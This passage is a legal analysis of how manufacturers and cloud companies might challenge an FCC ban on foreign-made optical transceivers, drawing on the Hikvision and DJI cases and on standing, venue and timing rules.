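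The D.C. Circuit heard the case in October, apparently on the 6th. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reported that the judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision. No decision seems to have followed. In June, the FCC (2026) acknowledged the pending lawsuit but still stopped imports of older models from Hikvision and other companies.

The court might not resolve the dispute over section 302, because the FCC argues that Hikvision sued too early, before the new power had caused it any concrete harm. The agency conceded that Hikvision might be able to raise the same arguments once the FCC actually restricted its products, which it did in June. If Hikvision eventually won on the merits, the FCC could lose its power to stop imports of older transceivers, but it could still refuse to authorize new ones.

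Hikvision and Dahua made a broader argument in 2023 based on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic or political importance. Some observers doubted at the time that the argument would work, and Pan did not discuss it. Cloud companies could raise it again by pointing to the ban's possible effect on AI construction. The government would reply that Congress clearly told the FCC to list dangerous communications equipment and stop authorizing it. That reply would be less convincing if the FCC imposed the ban on its own authority.

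### A ban without comments or published evidence

A transceiver company could also argue that the government banned a whole class of goods without hearing from anyone. DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026), which challenges the drone listing, alleges that the FCC skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

According to DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the company wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to invite an investigation of its drones. It says it received no reply and knows of no security agency that specifically investigated its products. It also points out that the determination behind the listing did not analyze any DJI product.

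The government would answer, as it did in the FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that the agency cannot refuse a listing once it has a determination. It could also rely on general exceptions in administrative law that let agencies skip public comment for military or foreign affairs functions or when they have good cause.

A listing is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of a comment round. A lack of evidence could be a bigger problem, because the government still has to justify the ban. If the FCC must follow the security agencies' determination, and those agencies never have to respond to a company's evidence, the company may have nobody to persuade. It is unclear how far a court reviewing an FCC listing would examine that determination.

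A recent ruling on another government list shows the promise and the limits of this objection. DJI, which is also on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, sued to be removed. On 14 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's view that DJI contributes to China's defense industry, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). The court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case.

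But the judges did not take DJI off the list. They faulted the lower court for relying only on unclassified material, so the government may still be able to defend its decision with classified evidence. It could try the same with transceivers, and a manufacturer would struggle to rebut evidence it could not see.

McNabb (2026) pointed out that the ruling did not affect the separate FCC listing of foreign-made drones. Similarly, if the FCC listed Innolight's modules, getting off the Pentagon's list would remove one argument against the company but would not restore its access to FCC authorization.

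### Foreign-made modules and the Chinese risk

If officials cited China to justify a ban but listed modules from every foreign country, opponents could argue that the ban was too broad. A module that an American company builds in Malaysia or a Japanese company builds in Japan does not obviously give the Chinese government access to an American data center.

The 2024 Hikvision ruling supports this argument. The court accepted the government documents that the FCC had used to define critical infrastructure, but it rejected the FCC's unexplained decision to include everything "connected to" the sectors and functions in them. A challenger could say that "foreign-made" is an equally careless substitute for "Chinese".

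The comparison is imperfect because the FCC wrote the definition of critical infrastructure, whereas the security agencies would write the definition of a foreign-made transceiver. The challenger would have to persuade the court to review the security agencies' reasoning as well as the FCC's, and judges are likely to give those agencies more leeway on security than they give the FCC.

The agencies could also give reasons that apply to all foreign production. Besides spying, they cited "massive supply chain disruption" and the strength of American industry in the drone determination, which the FCC quotes. For transceivers, they could argue that factories in allied countries use Chinese parts or that a war in Asia could cut off supplies from Malaysia and Taiwan. Conditional Approvals would also help the government's case, because it could say that safe foreign products had a way back into the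 market. A few paragraphs of explanation might satisfy a court.

A challenger might have a stronger argument that a finding about every foreign factory that makes transceivers is not the "specific determination" Congress required. DJI similarly questions whether a document that never mentioned the company can qualify. The government would answer that the finding is specific because it identifies a type of equipment and a risk.

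A successful challenge to the ban's breadth would help American and allied manufacturers much more than Chinese ones. If a court rejected the determination as too broad, the agencies could replace it with one limited to China, perhaps as quickly as the Department of War narrowed the inverter listing. The new determination would still ban Innolight but would let Coherent sell new modules from its foreign factories.

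### Who could sue, where and when

A company challenging the listing would have to show that the listing harmed it. Innolight could do so if the FCC listed its modules, and so could an American importer, a manufacturer with foreign factories, or a cloud company that had ordered a new model. General complaints about lost business might not be enough. In Hikvision's second case, the FCC criticized the company for not identifying customers who had canceled or reduced orders.

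American companies might be more sympathetic challengers than Chinese ones, but they would have more to lose. A manufacturer suing the government over a determination might also need a Conditional Approval from the Department of War.

Challenges to final FCC orders go directly to a federal appeals court, without a trial. A company can generally choose the D.C. Circuit or the circuit where it is based, and it has 60 days to file. Microsoft, for example, is based in Washington State and could sue in the Ninth Circuit.

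Getting a court ruling could be much harder, because the FCC's staff, not its commissioners, normally add equipment to the Covered List. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* that courts generally will not hear a company's challenge to a staff decision until the company has asked the full Commission to review it. The FCC says the company must also wait for the commissioners to decide, and they have no deadline.

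DJI is challenging that position. The FCC listed its products on 22 December 2025 and canceled authorizations less than 30 days old for 14 of them. The FCC probably could not cancel an SDoC in the same way, because neither it nor an outside body grants one. DJI expects the listing to cost it more than $1.5 billion in 2026. It filed a request for reconsideration with the FCC on the 30th day and sued in the Ninth Circuit on the 60th, each the last day allowed.

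The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case as "incurably premature". DJI replied that dismissal would let the agency avoid court review forever by never acting on the company's request. DJI also argued that the listing is unlawful if the staff's decision does not count as the Commission's, because Congress told "the Commission" to maintain the list. It added that the Constitution may require a more formal appointment for the officials in charge if the staff can ban whole categories of products without supervision.

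The FCC could avoid most of these arguments by having its commissioners vote on a transceiver listing. A vote would also let companies go to court sooner.

DJI suggested that the Ninth Circuit pause the case until November 2026 to give the FCC time to decide. November has passed, but there is no known ruling on the FCC's motion. Autel has separately asked the full Commission to review its own listing. It is unclear whether anyone has sued over the router, robot or inverter listings.

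If the staff listed transceivers on 14 December 2026, companies would have until 13 January 2027 to ask the FCC to reconsider or review the listing. Those that did would normally have 60 days to sue after the commissioners decided. The D.C. Circuit has held that a request for reconsideration stops the original 60-day period for suing, but DJI notes that the Ninth Circuit has not settled the question. A cautious company there might therefore do as DJI did and also sue within the original 60 days, by 12 February 2027, even though the FCC would call the lawsuit premature.

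The wait for an FCC decision could last longer than a generation of transceivers. The FCC took two years and seven months to reject a similar request from China Unicom. At that pace, it would decide a request filed in January 2027 in August 2029, after 3.2-terabit modules had probably gone into mass production. Even a company that won could miss most of the market for its product.
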